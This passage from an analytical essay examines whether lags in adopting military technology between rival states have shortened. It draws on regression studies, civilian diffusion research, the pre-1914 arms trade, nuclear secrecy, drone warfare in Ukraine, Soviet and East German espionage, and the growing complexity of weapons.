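where i is a country and j a weapon. The term a(i) stands for everything lasting about the country, b(j) for everything about the weapon that affects all countries alike, and X for five circumstances, each of which is either present or absent. The coefficients β are then the number of years by which each circumstance brings adoption forward. The table gives them for each circumstance alone, for all five together, and for all five with the country term included, which amounts to comparing each country with itself at other times. An asterisk marks estimates that are not statistically distinguishable from zero.

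| Circumstance | Alone | All five together | Compared with the same country at other times |
|---|---|---|---|
| At war within ten years of the weapon's first adoption | 4.7 | 2.8 | 2.5 |
| A neighbour adopts within the same ten years | 7.0 | 3.9 | 3.2 |
| National capabilities above the median | 7.3 | 4.7 | 1.1* |
| Income per person above the median | 6.3 | 4.5 | −0.3* |
| Democracy | 4.5 | 1.3* | −0.2* |

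Rich and powerful states adopt sooner, but this advantage disappears in the last column, where the country term absorbs it because countries seldom change their rank in wealth or power. In that column, a country still adopted a weapon about two and a half years sooner when it fought a war in the weapon's first decade, and about three years sooner when a neighbour adopted the weapon in that decade. Hariri and Wingender connect this to the security dilemma, the idea that a state cannot ignore a neighbour's new weapons even if the neighbour acquired them for defence.

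These patterns may not be causal. Every country is measured over the same ten years, so one that adopted a weapon in the second year and went to war in the ninth counts as having been at war, even though the war cannot have sped up adoption. Neighbours may also adopt at about the same time because they share a supplier or an ally.

States seem to have good reason to adopt new arms quickly. In 103 wars between states from 1816 to 2007, the side that started the war won 89 percent of the time when it had the more advanced arms and 50 percent when its arms were less advanced. The difference shrinks to between 22 and 34 percentage points when Hariri and Wingender allow for factors such as national power, type of government and arms adopted during the war. They leave open whether better arms caused the victories.

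### Why the regression cannot show a trend

These results do not show whether lags have become shorter. Each weapon has only one year of first adoption, so the term b(j) absorbs the effect of that date. If lags had fallen by one year per decade, a weapon first adopted in 1960 would have lags ten years shorter in every country than one first adopted in 1860. The regression would assign that difference to b(j), along with the weapon's price and everything else specific to it, and the coefficients in the table would not change. Hariri and Wingender acknowledge that the weapon terms also control for the period. They intended this because they were asking which countries adopt sooner.

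Plotting the estimates of b(j) against the year of first adoption would show any trend. The 2025 paper does not report those estimates or any other breakdown of lags by date, and nobody else appears to have published one. The dataset is public, so anyone could make the plot, but four problems would make it hard to interpret.

A weapon's price and its date of introduction are almost impossible to separate in Hariri and Wingender's data. Their regression covers 25 of the 29 weapons, leaving out two that were already common in 1816 and two that have only begun to spread. The eleven that appeared before 1900 are all rifles, muskets, machine guns or artillery, while thirteen of the fourteen that appeared later are tanks, aircraft or helicopters. Longer lags for later weapons might therefore show only that weapons had become more expensive. The fairest test available would be to compare the magazine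 rifles of the 1880s with the assault rifle, which dates from 1944 and is the one cheap weapon of the later period. However, small arms are the one kind of weapon whose spread after 1950 is poorly documented in existing databases.

The regression also leaves out states that have not adopted a weapon, so it understates recent lags, just as a table that lists only leads that have ended does. For example, the United States introduced the second generation of attack helicopter in 1986, so no lag observed by 2023 could exceed 37 years.

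New states have the opposite effect on the average lag. Dozens of countries became independent after 1945, most of them poor. They have no lag for weapons introduced before their independence, but they do have one for later jets and helicopters, so the average for recent weapons includes more poor countries than the average for old ones. Where Hariri and Wingender lacked records, they assumed that every state had magazine rifles and machine guns by 1945, and that every state independent since 1990 began with assault rifles.

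Finally, the list leaves out most of the weapons that great powers raced to build. The 2025 version includes only one of the twelve famous leads, the needle gun's. Its rules exclude the dreadnought, the atomic bomb and radar. Smokeless powder and explosive shells are missing because Hariri and Wingender could not find good enough records. Even a clear trend in these data would therefore describe land and air weapons that many states want, and might not hold for strategic weapons that only two or three can make.

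### Civilian adoption lags have fallen

*An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010), by the economists Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn, estimated adoption lags for 15 civilian technologies in 166 countries. It found that countries had adopted a technology 45 years after its invention on average, and that newer technologies had arrived sooner. Comin and Mestieri later found that lags in poor and rich countries had converged while the intensity of use had diverged. *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* (Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, 2026), written for the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), extended this work to 31 technologies in 139 countries, adding recent digital and renewable-energy technologies. It estimated an average lag of 41 years, with a fall from 50 years for technologies from before 1950 to 15 years for those from after 2000.

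These lags are estimates from a curve, whereas the arms lags come from documents. For most civilian technologies no one knows the year when the first telephone or tractor entered each country, but statisticians do know how many there were in later years. Fink and colleagues use the shape of that later growth to work out when it started. In its basic form the equation is

y = β1 + β2 · t + β3 · ln(t − τ − D) + error

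where y is the logarithm of the amount of the technology in use, t the year, τ the year of invention and D the country's lag. Because of the logarithm, growth is fast just after arrival and slows down later. Take a technology invented in 1900 and observed in 1950, with β3 equal to 1. In a country that adopted it after 10 years, the last term adds 1/40, or 2.5 percent, to growth in that year. In a country that adopted it after 40 years, it adds 1/10, or 10 percent. Steep growth therefore indicates a late start. The constant β1 moves the whole curve up or down, which lets Fink and colleagues separate a country that started late from one that started early but uses little.

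The estimates depend on the curve being correct, and they measure lags from invention, so they are not directly comparable with the arms lags. They do show a clear downward trend. A chart in WIPO's *World Intellectual Property Report 2026* (2026) shows average lags falling across selected technologies invented between 1750 and 2025, from ships to generative AI. WIPO's *How do new technologies diffuse?*, the chapter behind the chart, gives lags of almost 50 years for the telegraph, about 36 for the car and under 20 for the mobile phone. Third- and fourth-generation mobile networks often reached new markets within a few years, and people in nearly every country used ChatGPT within days of its release.

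The most recent data points exaggerate the fall in lags. A new generation of mobile network upgrades an existing one, and WIPO attributes ChatGPT's rapid spread to the internet already being in place. Recent technologies have also had little time to show long lags. But the decline from the telegraph to the car to the mobile phone does not depend on these recent data points, since each of those technologies needed new infrastructure, such as the telegraph's wires.

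Fink and colleagues report that the average lag across 139 countries fell from 50 years to 15, but the lag between peer rivals such as Britain and Germany could have fallen much less. Only 17 of the 139 countries are advanced economies, so the average mostly reflects the other 122. Suppose, as an extreme case, that the lag had stayed at 15 years in the advanced economies and fallen from 55 years to 15 in the others. The average would still have fallen from 50 years to 15, with no change among the countries most likely to be peer rivals. Fink and colleagues found that lags did fall in advanced economies, though less sharply than in developing countries.

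There is some evidence that diffusion sped up within one rich country, the United States. WIPO cites a study by Van den Bulte (2000) of 31 electrical products that American households bought between 1923 and 1996. In the middle of the century, a product could take more than a decade to go from a few homes to nearly all of them, and by the 1980s that time had roughly halved. Van den Bulte attributed the change to rising incomes, low unemployment, a changing population and the nature of the products. Rising incomes could correspond to larger military budgets, but most of these explanations have no obvious military counterpart.

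Fink and colleagues also estimate that developing economies, once they have a technology, use it about 53 percent as intensively as advanced ones. This gap widened over time for older technologies but shows signs of closing for those from after 2000. The gap can also be measured in years. By 1994 Vietnam had as many personal computers per person as the United States had in 1980, so it was 14 years behind in use, regardless of when its first computer arrived. The arms data include no comparable measure.

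### Small and simple technologies spread faster

How fast a technology spreads within a country is a separate question from when it arrives. *Drivers of Technology Diffusion Speed in Countries* (Greene, Gidden and colleagues, 2026) measures this speed using HATCH (Historical Adoption of Technologies), a dataset that covers industrial, agricultural, energy and digital technologies. The study started with 5,990 national time series for 130 technologies in 228 countries and kept the 1,750 series, covering 112 technologies, that fit an S-curve well.

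Greene and colleagues estimated k, the steepness of the S-curve, for each series. The time needed to grow from 10 to 90 percent of the final level is ln(81)/k, or about 4.4/k, so the median k of 0.16 means 27.5 years. This time fell from 44 years for the oldest technology in the data, which dates from 1743, to 7.2 years for the newest, from 2011. Each decade later that a technology came onto the market adds about 0.02 to k, which would shorten the median time by about three years. The date of market entry remained a good predictor of k when they held size, material use or lifetime constant, one at a time.

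Technologies also spread faster if they were small and cheap, used little material relative to their price, wore out quickly, or were simple and standardised. National characteristics mattered less. Research spending had no significant relationship with speed, and the effects of democracy and state capacity were inconsistent. No combination of characteristics explained more than 32 percent of the variation in speed.

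The trend in HATCH is probably somewhat exaggerated. The dataset contains only technologies that succeeded, and Greene and colleagues warn that the older ones may also be more complex and radical. Their filter may exaggerate the trend further. A technology from 2005 that spreads slowly has not yet levelled off, which makes an S-curve hard to fit, so slow recent technologies are more likely to be excluded than fast ones. Many technologies also have data from only a few countries, and 42 have data from only one.

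The civilian results from HATCH suggest that some weapons should spread faster than others. A rifle is small, cheap and standardised, while a modern fighter is large, expensive and complex, and stays in service for decades. We would therefore expect the rifle to spread fast and the fighter slowly in any century, and Hariri and Wingender's curves show this. The match is weaker evidence than it seems, though, because Greene and colleagues found that size, material use and lifetime did not predict speed for technologies that mainly firms buy, and an army is more like a firm than a household.

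### Competition between states and waves of adoption

Civilian technologies may also have spread in waves over the past two centuries, rather than along a steady trend. Milner and Solstad, in *Technological Change and the International System*, examined twenty important technologies, including railways, telephones and tractors, in nearly 160 countries. They measured the yearly growth in the amount of each technology per person. After adjusting for differences between countries and between technologies, they found that many countries adopted many technologies quickly in some periods and slowly in others.

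Milner and Solstad attribute changes in the speed of adoption to politics. New technology hurts established industries, which lobby governments to block it. Governments often can, because most countries get nearly all their technology from abroad. But governments are more willing to override these industries when they fear other states. Stalin appealed to this fear in 1931 when he told the Soviet Union that it was 50 or 100 years behind the advanced countries and had ten years to close the gap. Milner and Solstad found that countries adopted technologies faster when power was spread among several states than when it was concentrated in a few, and that changes in the concentration of power came before changes in adoption.

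Milner and Solstad's theory concerns the whole international system, while Hariri and Wingender's concerns a country and its neighbours, but both studies found that threatened states adopt technology sooner. If the waves also apply to arms, the length of a lead depends on how intense the rivalry is at the time and not only on the date. Leads would then be short before 1914, when several great powers competed, and long in the 1990s, when the United States had no equal. That fits the long American lead in precision strike. Someone comparing a quiet period with a tense one could then mistake a change in rivalry for a long-run trend. Milner and Solstad did not test this on weapons, so the link to arms is an inference.

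### Patents on military inventions

Most scholars of defence research have expected military technology to spread less easily than civilian technology, because governments classify it, restrict its export and buy it from a few specialised firms. Schmid (2017), in *The Diffusion of Military Technology*, tested this on about 17,700 inventions patented between 2006 and 2010 by the 35 organisations with the most military patents, among them Boeing, Raytheon and the US Navy. He counted 2,112 of the inventions as military. Most of the organisations also patent civilian inventions, so he could compare the two kinds within the same set of organisations.

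Schmid measured diffusion by counting the later patents that cited each invention, controlling for the invention's breadth, the size of its field, the number of countries where it was patented and the year. Military inventions received about 3 percent fewer citations than comparable civilian ones, a statistically insignificant difference. Excluding American patents widened the gap to about 10 percent, just short of statistical significance. About 0.4 percent of inventions in each group were very influential. Schmid suggests that secrecy and export controls may slow the spread of military technology, but that it also includes an unusual number of general-purpose inventions, which many later inventors can use.

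This is evidence that later inventors build on military patents, but it is weak evidence about whether rivals do. A citation from another team at Boeing counts as much as one from a Chinese laboratory. A state that copies a missile has no reason to cite anyone, and inventions that a government keeps secret do not appear in public patents. Five years of patents is also too short a period to show a long-run trend.

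### Whether arms followed the civilian pattern

Weapons have spread along the same S-shaped curve as hybrid maize and telephones, and cheap weapons have spread more widely than expensive ones. The claim about military leads depends on whether adoption lags have shortened. Studies have found that they have for civilian technologies, but no published study has measured this for arms.

There is also reason to doubt that the decline carries over to arms. Outside western Europe, arms have spread faster than civilian technology, according to Hariri and Wingender's *Arms Technology and the Coercive Imbalance Outside Western Europe* (2024). Their explanation is that one organisation decides for the whole army, whereas thousands of firms or households must each decide whether to adopt a civilian technology. The copper plating of ships' hulls is a good example because both navies and merchants could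 use it. The Royal Navy began to copper its large warships in 1779 and had finished the entire fleet by 1786, when 3 percent of the British merchant ships registered with Lloyd's had coppered hulls. Thirty years later the figure was still only 18 percent. Navies also changed from sail to steam much sooner than merchant fleets.

If armies already adopted new weapons quickly, they had less room to speed up. Much of the fall in civilian lags came from faster adoption in poor countries, rising incomes and the use of existing networks. Low incomes and missing networks did little to delay a great power that wanted a rival's new gun. The six-year Franco-German lag in artillery dates from 1898, when civilian technologies still took decades to spread. The civilian record therefore supports the idea that a new weapon will reach the average country sooner than it once did, provided that the weapon is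 cheap enough. It gives much less support to the idea that the weapon will reach a peer rival sooner.

Researchers could learn more about peer rivals from the arms data by comparing only the few states at the frontier, rifles with rifles and tanks with tanks. Until they do, the best figure for weapons in general is the average of five to ten years for the leading states. That average covers two centuries, so it doesn't show whether diffusion sped up over the period.

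## Trade, published science, commercial industry and espionage as ways of catching up

The adoption data do not show whether peer rivals match new weapons sooner than they used to. Strategists who think catch-up has become faster usually credit trade, published science, dual-use industry and espionage. Each of these could explain a long decline in catch-up times only if it saves rivals a good deal of time and is easier for them to use now than in 1900.

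### The arms trade before 1914 and after 1945

Between 1870 and 1914 the large arms firms sold their best products to almost any government that could pay. Krupp, the German steelmaker, exported about half of its guns. In 1883 the British firm Armstrong launched the *Esmeralda* for Chile. The ship is usually counted as the first modern protected cruiser (a fast warship with an armoured deck over its engines). Hiram Maxim and his partners licensed his machine gun so widely that the British, German and Russian armies all went to war in 1914 with versions of it.

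Rivals also sold technology to each other. In the 1890s Krupp developed a process for hardening armour plate and licensed it to steelmakers in Britain and the United States. The *Dreadnought* carried Krupp-type armour.

Buying weapons abroad saved the most time for countries that could not build them. In January 1910 Brazil commissioned a dreadnought built by the British firm Armstrong, 37 months after HMS *Dreadnought* entered service and before France, Russia or Italy had one. Germany, which built its own, had taken 34 months. Japan also used its purchases to learn how to build warships. All four of its battleships at Tsushima, where it destroyed a Russian fleet in 1905, came from British yards. A few years later it ordered the battlecruiser *Kongō* from Vickers, and by 1915 Japanese yards had built three sister ships. Japan took about twenty years to go from ordering its first modern battleships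 in Britain to building equally good ones at home.

The Cold War closed much of this trade, since the superpowers armed their allies and clients and refused each other. In an early exception, the British government let Rolls-Royce sell jet engines to the Soviet Union in 1946. Soviet engineers saved time by copying them without a licence, and the copy powered the MiG-15, which in 1950 outperformed every American jet in Korea until the F-86 Sabre arrived. China got Soviet fighters and the factories to make them in the 1950s, then lost its Soviet advisers in 1960 when the two governments quarrelled. The United States has never exported its F-22 fighter, and in 2019 it expelled Turkey from the F-35 programme for buying Russian air-defence missiles.

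Great powers could buy weapons from one another more freely in 1900 than at any time since 1945, so trade can't explain a steady shortening of the leads between them. It does help explain why so many smaller states own good weapons that they could not make.

### What scientific publication gave away

Scientists were also sharing their results freely by 1900. The Royal Society coordinated a catalogue of the titles of nearly all scientific papers, with tables of contents in four languages, and the leading nations had founded an international association of academies. The First World War ended this free exchange. Journals arrived late, conferences admitted scientists from only one side, and after the war Allied scientists boycotted their German and Austrian colleagues.

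Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger (2018), in *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production*, used the break in scientific contact during the First World War to measure the value of access to foreign research. They collected the papers in 160 leading journals from 1900 to 1930 and found that the share of citations going to recent work from the enemy camp fell by about 85 percent relative to citations of work from home. Citations to enemy work from before the war did not fall disproportionately, so the reason was probably that scientists no longer knew what the other side was doing, rather than patriotism.

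They then compared scientists who had relied on the best foreign research, such as American biochemists, with scientists who had relied on the best research from home, such as American biologists. After 1914 the biochemists' yearly output of papers fell by about 30 percent compared with the biologists'. Scientists in the first group also produced less work that earned Nobel nominations and coined fewer new scientific terms that later appeared in patents. The loss was at least twice as large for those who had depended on the most cited 1 percent of papers as for those who had depended on the top 3 or 5 percent.

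The comparison controls for disruption that affected all scientists alike, and the result holds when Iaria and colleagues leave out chemists, who did most of the weapons work. But the result concerns the production of new science, and a state that wants to copy a weapon mostly needs existing science. The finding most relevant to catching up is that a small number of papers carries much of the value, so a government or a group of scientists might slow a rival by withholding only a few papers.

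From 1939, some physicists tried to keep research on nuclear fission secret. Weart (1976), in *Scientists with a secret*, reconstructed the attempt from letters and interviews. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee in New York, had worried about nuclear chain reactions since 1933. When he heard early in 1939 that uranium atoms split, he asked Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep further work secret. He also wrote to Frédéric Joliot in Paris. Fermi first answered "Nuts!" but eventually agreed to hold back the Columbia results, and British physicists promised support. Joliot's group nevertheless published its finding that fission releases neutrons. Joliot disliked secrecy on principle, doubted that everyone would keep such a pact, and feared losing the credit and the money for his work on nuclear power. Self-censorship became fairly complete only in 1940, more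 than a year after Szilard's first efforts.

By 1940, published research had shown that neutrons split uranium, that each fission releases two or three more neutrons, and that the rare isotope uranium-235 is the one that fissions. From 1940, physicists kept three results secret: that carbon can slow neutrons well enough to run a reactor, that a reactor can make plutonium, and that a bomb needs only a modest amount of uranium-235. The secrecy about carbon probably hurt Germany, whose physicists gave up on graphite, a cheap form of carbon, after their own mistaken measurement.

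Soviet physicists used published research in their early work on the atomic bomb. According to TIME's *Russian Manhattan Project*, a team at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, concluded from papers of 1939 and 1940 that Soviet nuclear physics was as advanced as any other country's. In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *David Holloway’s Interview* (2018), the historian David Holloway described how Yakov Zeldovich and Yulii Khariton calculated in 1941 that a bomb would need about 10 kilograms of material. They started from an article on critical mass that Rudolf Peierls had published in a Cambridge journal. Peierls and Otto Frisch used the same article for the secret memorandum that began the British bomb project. Zeldovich and Khariton got no further because Germany invaded.

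Stopping publication could also reveal that secret work was under way. During the war, TIME reported that the *Physical Review*, the main American physics journal, had shrunk from two issues a month to one because so little non-secret research remained. Georgy Flerov, a physicist serving as a Red Army lieutenant, looked through foreign journals in 1942 and found no articles on nuclear topics. He concluded that Western scientists were working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet one, according to Scientific Russia's anniversary note *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*. It is unclear how much the letter mattered. Holloway attributes Stalin's September 1942 order to restart nuclear research to intelligence about German work.

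The Smyth Report, the physicist Henry Smyth's official account of the US bomb project, then made a great deal of nuclear research public again. The US government released it on 12 August 1945, three days after the bombing of Nagasaki. It described the methods for separating uranium and producing plutonium, but left out implosion, which uses explosives to squeeze a plutonium core. Soviet publishers printed tens of thousands of copies of a translation. Readers could not build a bomb from the report, but they learned which of several expensive methods had worked.

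After the war many American scientists argued that the only real secret had been that a bomb was possible, and that Hiroshima had disclosed it. In the comments on his essay *Why spy?*, the historian of nuclear secrecy Wellerstein (2015) contrasted this with the view of better-informed generals such as Leslie Groves, who thought that secrecy could raise a rival's costs and buy time even if it could not prevent a bomb. Both were partly right, but Groves's forecast that the Soviets would need about two decades to build one was far too long. Asterisk's *How Long Until Armageddon?* recounts that many of the physicists who had worked under him had met their Soviet counterparts between the wars and thought them as able as anyone.

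The internet has since made scientific papers far easier to get. Nobody has measured how many months or years this saves a country that is trying to catch up, and the fission case suggests the answer depends on who is reading. The published physics was enough to start capable physicists in several countries on the same calculations, but none of them could build a bomb from it without a large industrial effort.

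### Drones and commercial parts

Among these ways of catching up, the case for growth over time is strongest for commercial industry. In the mid-1960s the US government paid for about two-thirds of American research and development. By the early 2020s it paid for about a fifth, and companies paid for most of the rest. Rivals can often buy the products of commercial research on the open market.

The first armed drones were military products, and they spread slowly. An American Predator fired a missile in Afghanistan on 7 October 2001, the first night of the war there. For most of the next decade the only other users were Britain, which bought American drones, and Israel, which said little about its own. China was offering armed models for export by the early 2010s and sold them to countries such as Iraq, Nigeria and Saudi Arabia, several of which could not get American ones because of export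 controls. Turkey followed with the Bayraktar TB2. Russia's forces received their first comparable drone, the Orion, in about 2020.

Counting from 2001, China took about ten years to catch up on armed drones and Russia nearly twenty, far longer than for the atomic bomb. The Predator was harder to copy than it looked, because besides a propeller aircraft with a camera it needed satellite links, ground stations, light guided missiles and trained crews. Russia also had less use for it than the United States had in Afghanistan, because the Russian army planned for war against modern air defences. Such drones did prove vulnerable to Russian air defences in 2022. Ukraine's TB2s destroyed Russian vehicles in the first weeks of the invasion, but they had largely disappeared from the front line within months.

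The Russian and Ukrainian armies first used off-the-shelf Chinese quadcopters for reconnaissance, then strapped explosives to racing drones that a pilot steers through video goggles. These first-person-view drones cost a few hundred dollars each and consist mostly of Chinese commercial parts. Ukrainian volunteers led the way in using them on a large scale in the first half of 2023, but by the end of that year Russia had caught up and in places had more. Ukraine made well over a million of them in 2024.

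Since then, the time an innovation has stayed unmatched has varied enormously:

- Radio settings and software last for weeks. Jammers learn to block a drone's frequency, the operators change it, and the jammers adapt again. American guided weapons met the same problem. Daniel Patt of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, told a congressional subcommittee in 2024 that the satellite-guided Excalibur shell hit its target 70 percent of the time when Ukraine first used it and 6 percent after six weeks of Russian jamming.
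- Drones on fibre-optic cable stayed ahead for months. The drone unwinds a hair-thin cable behind it, so no jammer can cut its link to the pilot. Russia used them in numbers from the summer of 2024, especially in its Kursk region. Ukrainian makers had their own by the end of the year, and Ukrainian units flew them widely in 2025, although Russia still had more.
- Armed sea drones stayed ahead for years. Ukraine attacked the Russian fleet at Sevastopol with them in October 2022. Russia's first known success with one came in August 2025, when it hit the Ukrainian ship *Simferopol*.

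Ukraine's lead over Russia in sea drones lasted 34 months, as long as Germany took to respond to the *Dreadnought*. Russia had little reason to hurry, though, because Ukraine had few warships left to sink. The common claim that innovations in Ukraine give an advantage for only weeks is true mainly of countermeasures to particular settings. Copying a new type of drone has taken months even when its parts are on sale, and much longer when the other side had little need of it.

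Commercial parts are probably only one reason why leads in small drones have been short in Ukraine. Hariri and Wingender found that countries at war adopt weapons earlier, and the First World War also had leads of about half a year. German troops released chlorine, an ordinary industrial chemical, at Ypres in April 1915, and British troops used it at Loos five months later. The drones are evidence that leads are short when both sides can buy the components, but not that leads in long wars between industrial states have become shorter since 1915.

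Russia and Ukraine both depend on China for drone parts. Chinese restrictions have pushed Ukraine to make more of its own, but for years neither side could count on having parts that the other could not get. Commercial industry therefore does most to shorten leads when a weapon consists mostly of parts with a civilian market. The Predator drone, which depended on military systems with no civilian market, kept its lead for a decade.

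### What spies saved the Soviet bomb programme

Espionage is the oldest of the four channels. In the sixth century, two monks smuggled silkworm eggs out of China to the Byzantine Empire, probably inside bamboo canes, breaking China's hold on silk production. Around 1800, American agents toured Britain looking for new machines and skilled workers who could run them.

The Soviet atomic bomb is the best-known case, and it shows how much has to happen between stealing a secret and using it. In July 1941 a committee of British physicists reported that a bomb was feasible with about 25 pounds of highly enriched uranium. A Soviet agent in London had passed the report to Moscow by October, but the Soviet government did not act on it then. The German army was approaching Moscow, and Lavrentiy Beria, the head of the secret police, suspected a trap. According to Holloway, Igor Kurchatov, the physicist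 who would lead the project, first read the report about a year later.

The most valuable Soviet intelligence came from Klaus Fuchs, a German-born British physicist at Los Alamos. He told the Soviets that reactor-made plutonium gives off stray neutrons, which would set off a simple bomb too early, and he described the implosion design that solved the problem. Soviet scientists had no plutonium to test and did not know about the stray neutrons. Khariton, who directed the Soviet weapons laboratory, told Holloway that he and Kurchatov copied the American design because they were under pressure to work quickly. In a letter quoted by the Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995), Kurchatov wrote that espionage had allowed his team "to bypass many very labor-intensive phases of working out the problem".

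Estimates of the time saved agree fairly well. Gordon Dean, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, said in November 1950 that Fuchs had speeded up the Soviet work by one to two years, according to a newspaper report headlined *Great Help Given Russia by British Spy*. The Federation of American Scientists later cited estimates of about two years for all the spies together. Holloway's view, as summarised by the Carnegie Corporation, is that they saved months or even years. On Dean's figures, Fuchs shortened the American lead by between a fifth and a third, from 61 to 73 months down to 49.

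Estimates of how much time espionage saved the Soviet bomb project are informed guesses. Wellerstein thinks the saving is hard to quantify because Soviet scientists did not fully trust the stolen material and repeated all the work themselves. He also notes that most of the labour in making a bomb goes into producing the uranium or plutonium, where spies helped less. The Soviet schedule supports him. Kurchatov first promised a bomb in 1947, but the Soviet Union had almost no uranium of its own in August 1945, problems with the first production reactor shut it for a year, and enriched uranium did not arrive until 1951. By then more than 600,000 people were working on the project in some way, about 200,000 of them mining uranium in Eastern Europe.

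A single find of uranium may have saved the Soviet Union nearly as much time as Fuchs's espionage did. In 1945 Khariton and a colleague discovered about 100 tons of uranium oxide hidden in a German town, and according to Khariton, Kurchatov reckoned that it brought their first experimental reactor forward by a year. The Soviet Union took four years to get from Stalin's order for a crash programme to its first test, even though it had a working design for most of that time, while the United States had taken about three years without one.

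### Industrial espionage in East Germany

The effect of espionage on the development of the bomb is hard to measure because it is a single case. The effect of East German espionage is easier to measure because part of the foreign intelligence archive of the Stasi, the East German secret police, survived. *Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (Glitz and Meyersson, 2020) uses the archive's database of what informants in the West sent to East Germany from 1970 to 1989. The database holds 189,725 items, each with a date, a source and keywords. Most of the informants were ordinary salaried engineers and scientists, such as one at the American chipmaker Texas Instruments.

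Glitz and Meyersson used the keywords to assign each item to an industry. They then asked whether industries that received more stolen information closed more of their gap with West Germany in total factor productivity, the output that an industry gets from a given amount of labour and capital. In simplified form, the regression is

change in gap = −β · (earlier flow of information) + controls + error

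where the controls include research spending on both sides and the size of the gap at the start. A one standard deviation increase in the flow of information narrowed the gap by 7.3 percentage points, as ITIF's *Cold War Productivity Gap Between East and West Germany Would Have Been* (2022) reported. Without any espionage, the ratio of East German to West German productivity would have been 13.3 percent lower by the end of the Cold War.

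A 13.3 percent difference equals about seven years of growth if productivity grows by 2 percent a year. By this rough estimate, two decades of spying kept East Germany from falling another seven years behind but did not let it catch up.

One objection is that the Stasi may have spied most in industries that were going to grow quickly anyway. To address this, Glitz and Meyersson used only information from informants already in place at the start, and separately looked at what happened when an informant suddenly stopped reporting. Both tests gave somewhat larger effects. As expected, espionage had no effect on the gap between West Germany and other developed countries.

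The size of the total effect is less certain than its direction. In an earlier draft, Glitz and Meyersson (2017) found almost the same effect per standard deviation, 6.9 points, but a much smaller total. Without espionage, the average gap, 189 percent in 1989, would have been only 6.3 percentage points larger, but the electronics gap would have been 562 percent instead of 416. Most of the gains came from a few high-quality items, and the effect was strongest in the industries closest to the West German technological frontier. If that also holds for weapons, a peer rival gains more from theft than a state that is far behind.

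This design measures factories, not weapons, and East Germany could not trade freely with the West, so it relied on spying for technology that other countries could get through imports and investment. It also can't show whether spying has become easier. ITIF expects cyberattacks to make theft cheaper and more widespread, which is plausible, since a Stasi informant had to photograph or carry out documents that an intruder can now copy by the million. But nobody has comparable archives for recent decades, and victims of theft often don't know about it.

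### Whether stealing keeps a country behind

*Soviet Acquisition of Militarily Significant Western Technology* (1985), the most detailed account of Soviet technology theft, suggests that theft could save years of research without bringing a weapon into service sooner. The US government published the report without naming the agency that wrote it. The copy in the defence department's archive lists the Office of the Secretary of Defense as the originator, but the CIA probably wrote it. In *Letter to (Sanitized) from Robert M. Gates*, Gates, then the CIA's deputy director for intelligence, hinted at this by telling the recipient that he might find "the graphics and style familiar".

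The Soviet Military Industrial Commission, which oversaw weapons development, collected requests from designers and passed them to the spy services and other collectors. Between 1976 and 1980 it obtained more than 30,000 pieces of Western equipment and 400,000 documents. By the early 1980s more than 5,000 military research projects a year were benefiting from such material. The Soviets estimated that documents on the American F-18 fighter saved their radar and aviation industries about five years of development. Projects near completion could save up to two years.

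Much of this Soviet collection was hardly espionage, since about 90 percent of the roughly 100,000 documents gathered each year were unclassified, including conference papers and NASA studies. Published science and spying thus supplied the same users. The figures may also be inflated, because Soviet managers had reason to exaggerate their savings, as the 1985 account acknowledges, and the US government wanted public support for stricter export controls.

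Even so, it concluded that the basic time for fielding advanced Soviet weapons remained "about the same". Designers used the time they saved to attempt more complex weapons. Stolen technology therefore improved Soviet weapons without clearly shortening the time needed to field them, although fielding better weapons on the usual schedule is also a form of catching up.

The same account predicted that the Soviet Union would go on depending on Western innovation. Soviet rules required designers to compare every major project with the best Western equivalent, so Western designs set the direction of Soviet ones. The Soviet computer family Ryad copied IBM's 370, and one Soviet microprocessor copied Intel's 8080A so closely that its part number included the American one. Copying worked while chips were simple. As chips grew more complex, engineers would have to trace hundreds of thousands of connections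 and master the manufacturing steps, and the account predicted that the Soviet lag in microelectronics would grow. Copying is difficult partly because it requires tacit knowledge, which stolen documents cannot contain.

The historian Kristie Macrakis concluded from Stasi files that East Germany's scientific espionage ultimately failed, because the state spent money on stealing instead of inventing and because secrecy was bad for science. Glitz and Meyersson later also found that spying tended to crowd out ordinary research there, but they disagree with her overall verdict because the productivity gains outweighed the losses.

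The Soviet hydrogen bomb is a small natural experiment on how much espionage helps a country catch up. In 1948 Fuchs passed on an American design known as the classical Super. According to Holloway, the Soviet leadership set up two groups and gave the stolen material only to Zeldovich's, not to the one that included Andrei Sakharov. The classical Super proved unworkable in both countries. Sakharov, apparently without help from intelligence, thought of the layered design used in the partial fusion bomb of August 1953. Holloway thinks that Soviet physicists also worked out the two-stage principle of the 1955 bomb on their own.

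Theft does not always lead to dependence. The United States copied British machines and then became the leading industrial power. The second Soviet atomic bomb, tested in 1951, was a lighter design of the Soviets' own. According to the 1985 account, Soviet tank designers used Western technology to improve a capability that already equalled or exceeded the West's. In each case the country had, or was building, strong research or industry of its own and used the stolen material as a starting point, whereas East Germany used it more as a substitute.

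A country that continues to depend on copying can still keep the leader's advantage short. It cannot start until the leader has made something worth stealing, so it stays behind by about the time it takes to steal a design and put it into production. The same may be true of AI developers that rely on distillation. Faster theft shortens this lag, but not below the time needed for production, which took up most of the four years between the first American and Soviet atomic tests.

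## Weapons that have become harder to copy

If each generation of weapons takes longer to put into production, even with a stolen design, leads between great powers should be getting longer. *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (Gilli and Gilli 2019, in *International Security*) makes the fullest case for this. It argues that weapons have become so complex that copying them is harder now than before 1914, even with global trade and cyber espionage.

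The Gillis challenged an assumption, shared by many scholars of international relations, that latecomers can easily copy military technology. The economic historian Alexander Gerschenkron had argued that latecomers have an "advantage of backwardness" because they can skip the leader's mistakes and save most of the cost of research. Horowitz applied a similar idea to weapons. He thought that specific technologies were not hard to copy, and warned that closer links with civilian industry could make military technology increasingly "lootable". The political scientist Robert Farley wrote in The Diplomat's *Is China's Path to Military Parity With the US* (2019) that if the Gillis are right, the first mover's advantage may be growing, although most people believe it is shrinking.

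### How complexity slows a copier

Gilli and Gilli measure the complexity of combat aircraft by the number of components, lines of code and engineers. They count hundreds of components in a combat aircraft of the 1930s, tens of thousands in the 1950s and 300,000 in the 2010s. The F-4 Phantom of 1958 had 1,000 lines of code, the F-22 stealth fighter had 1.7 million and the F-35 had 5.6 million. Fifty engineers designed the F-117, the first stealth aircraft to enter service, and more than 6,000 worked on the F-35.

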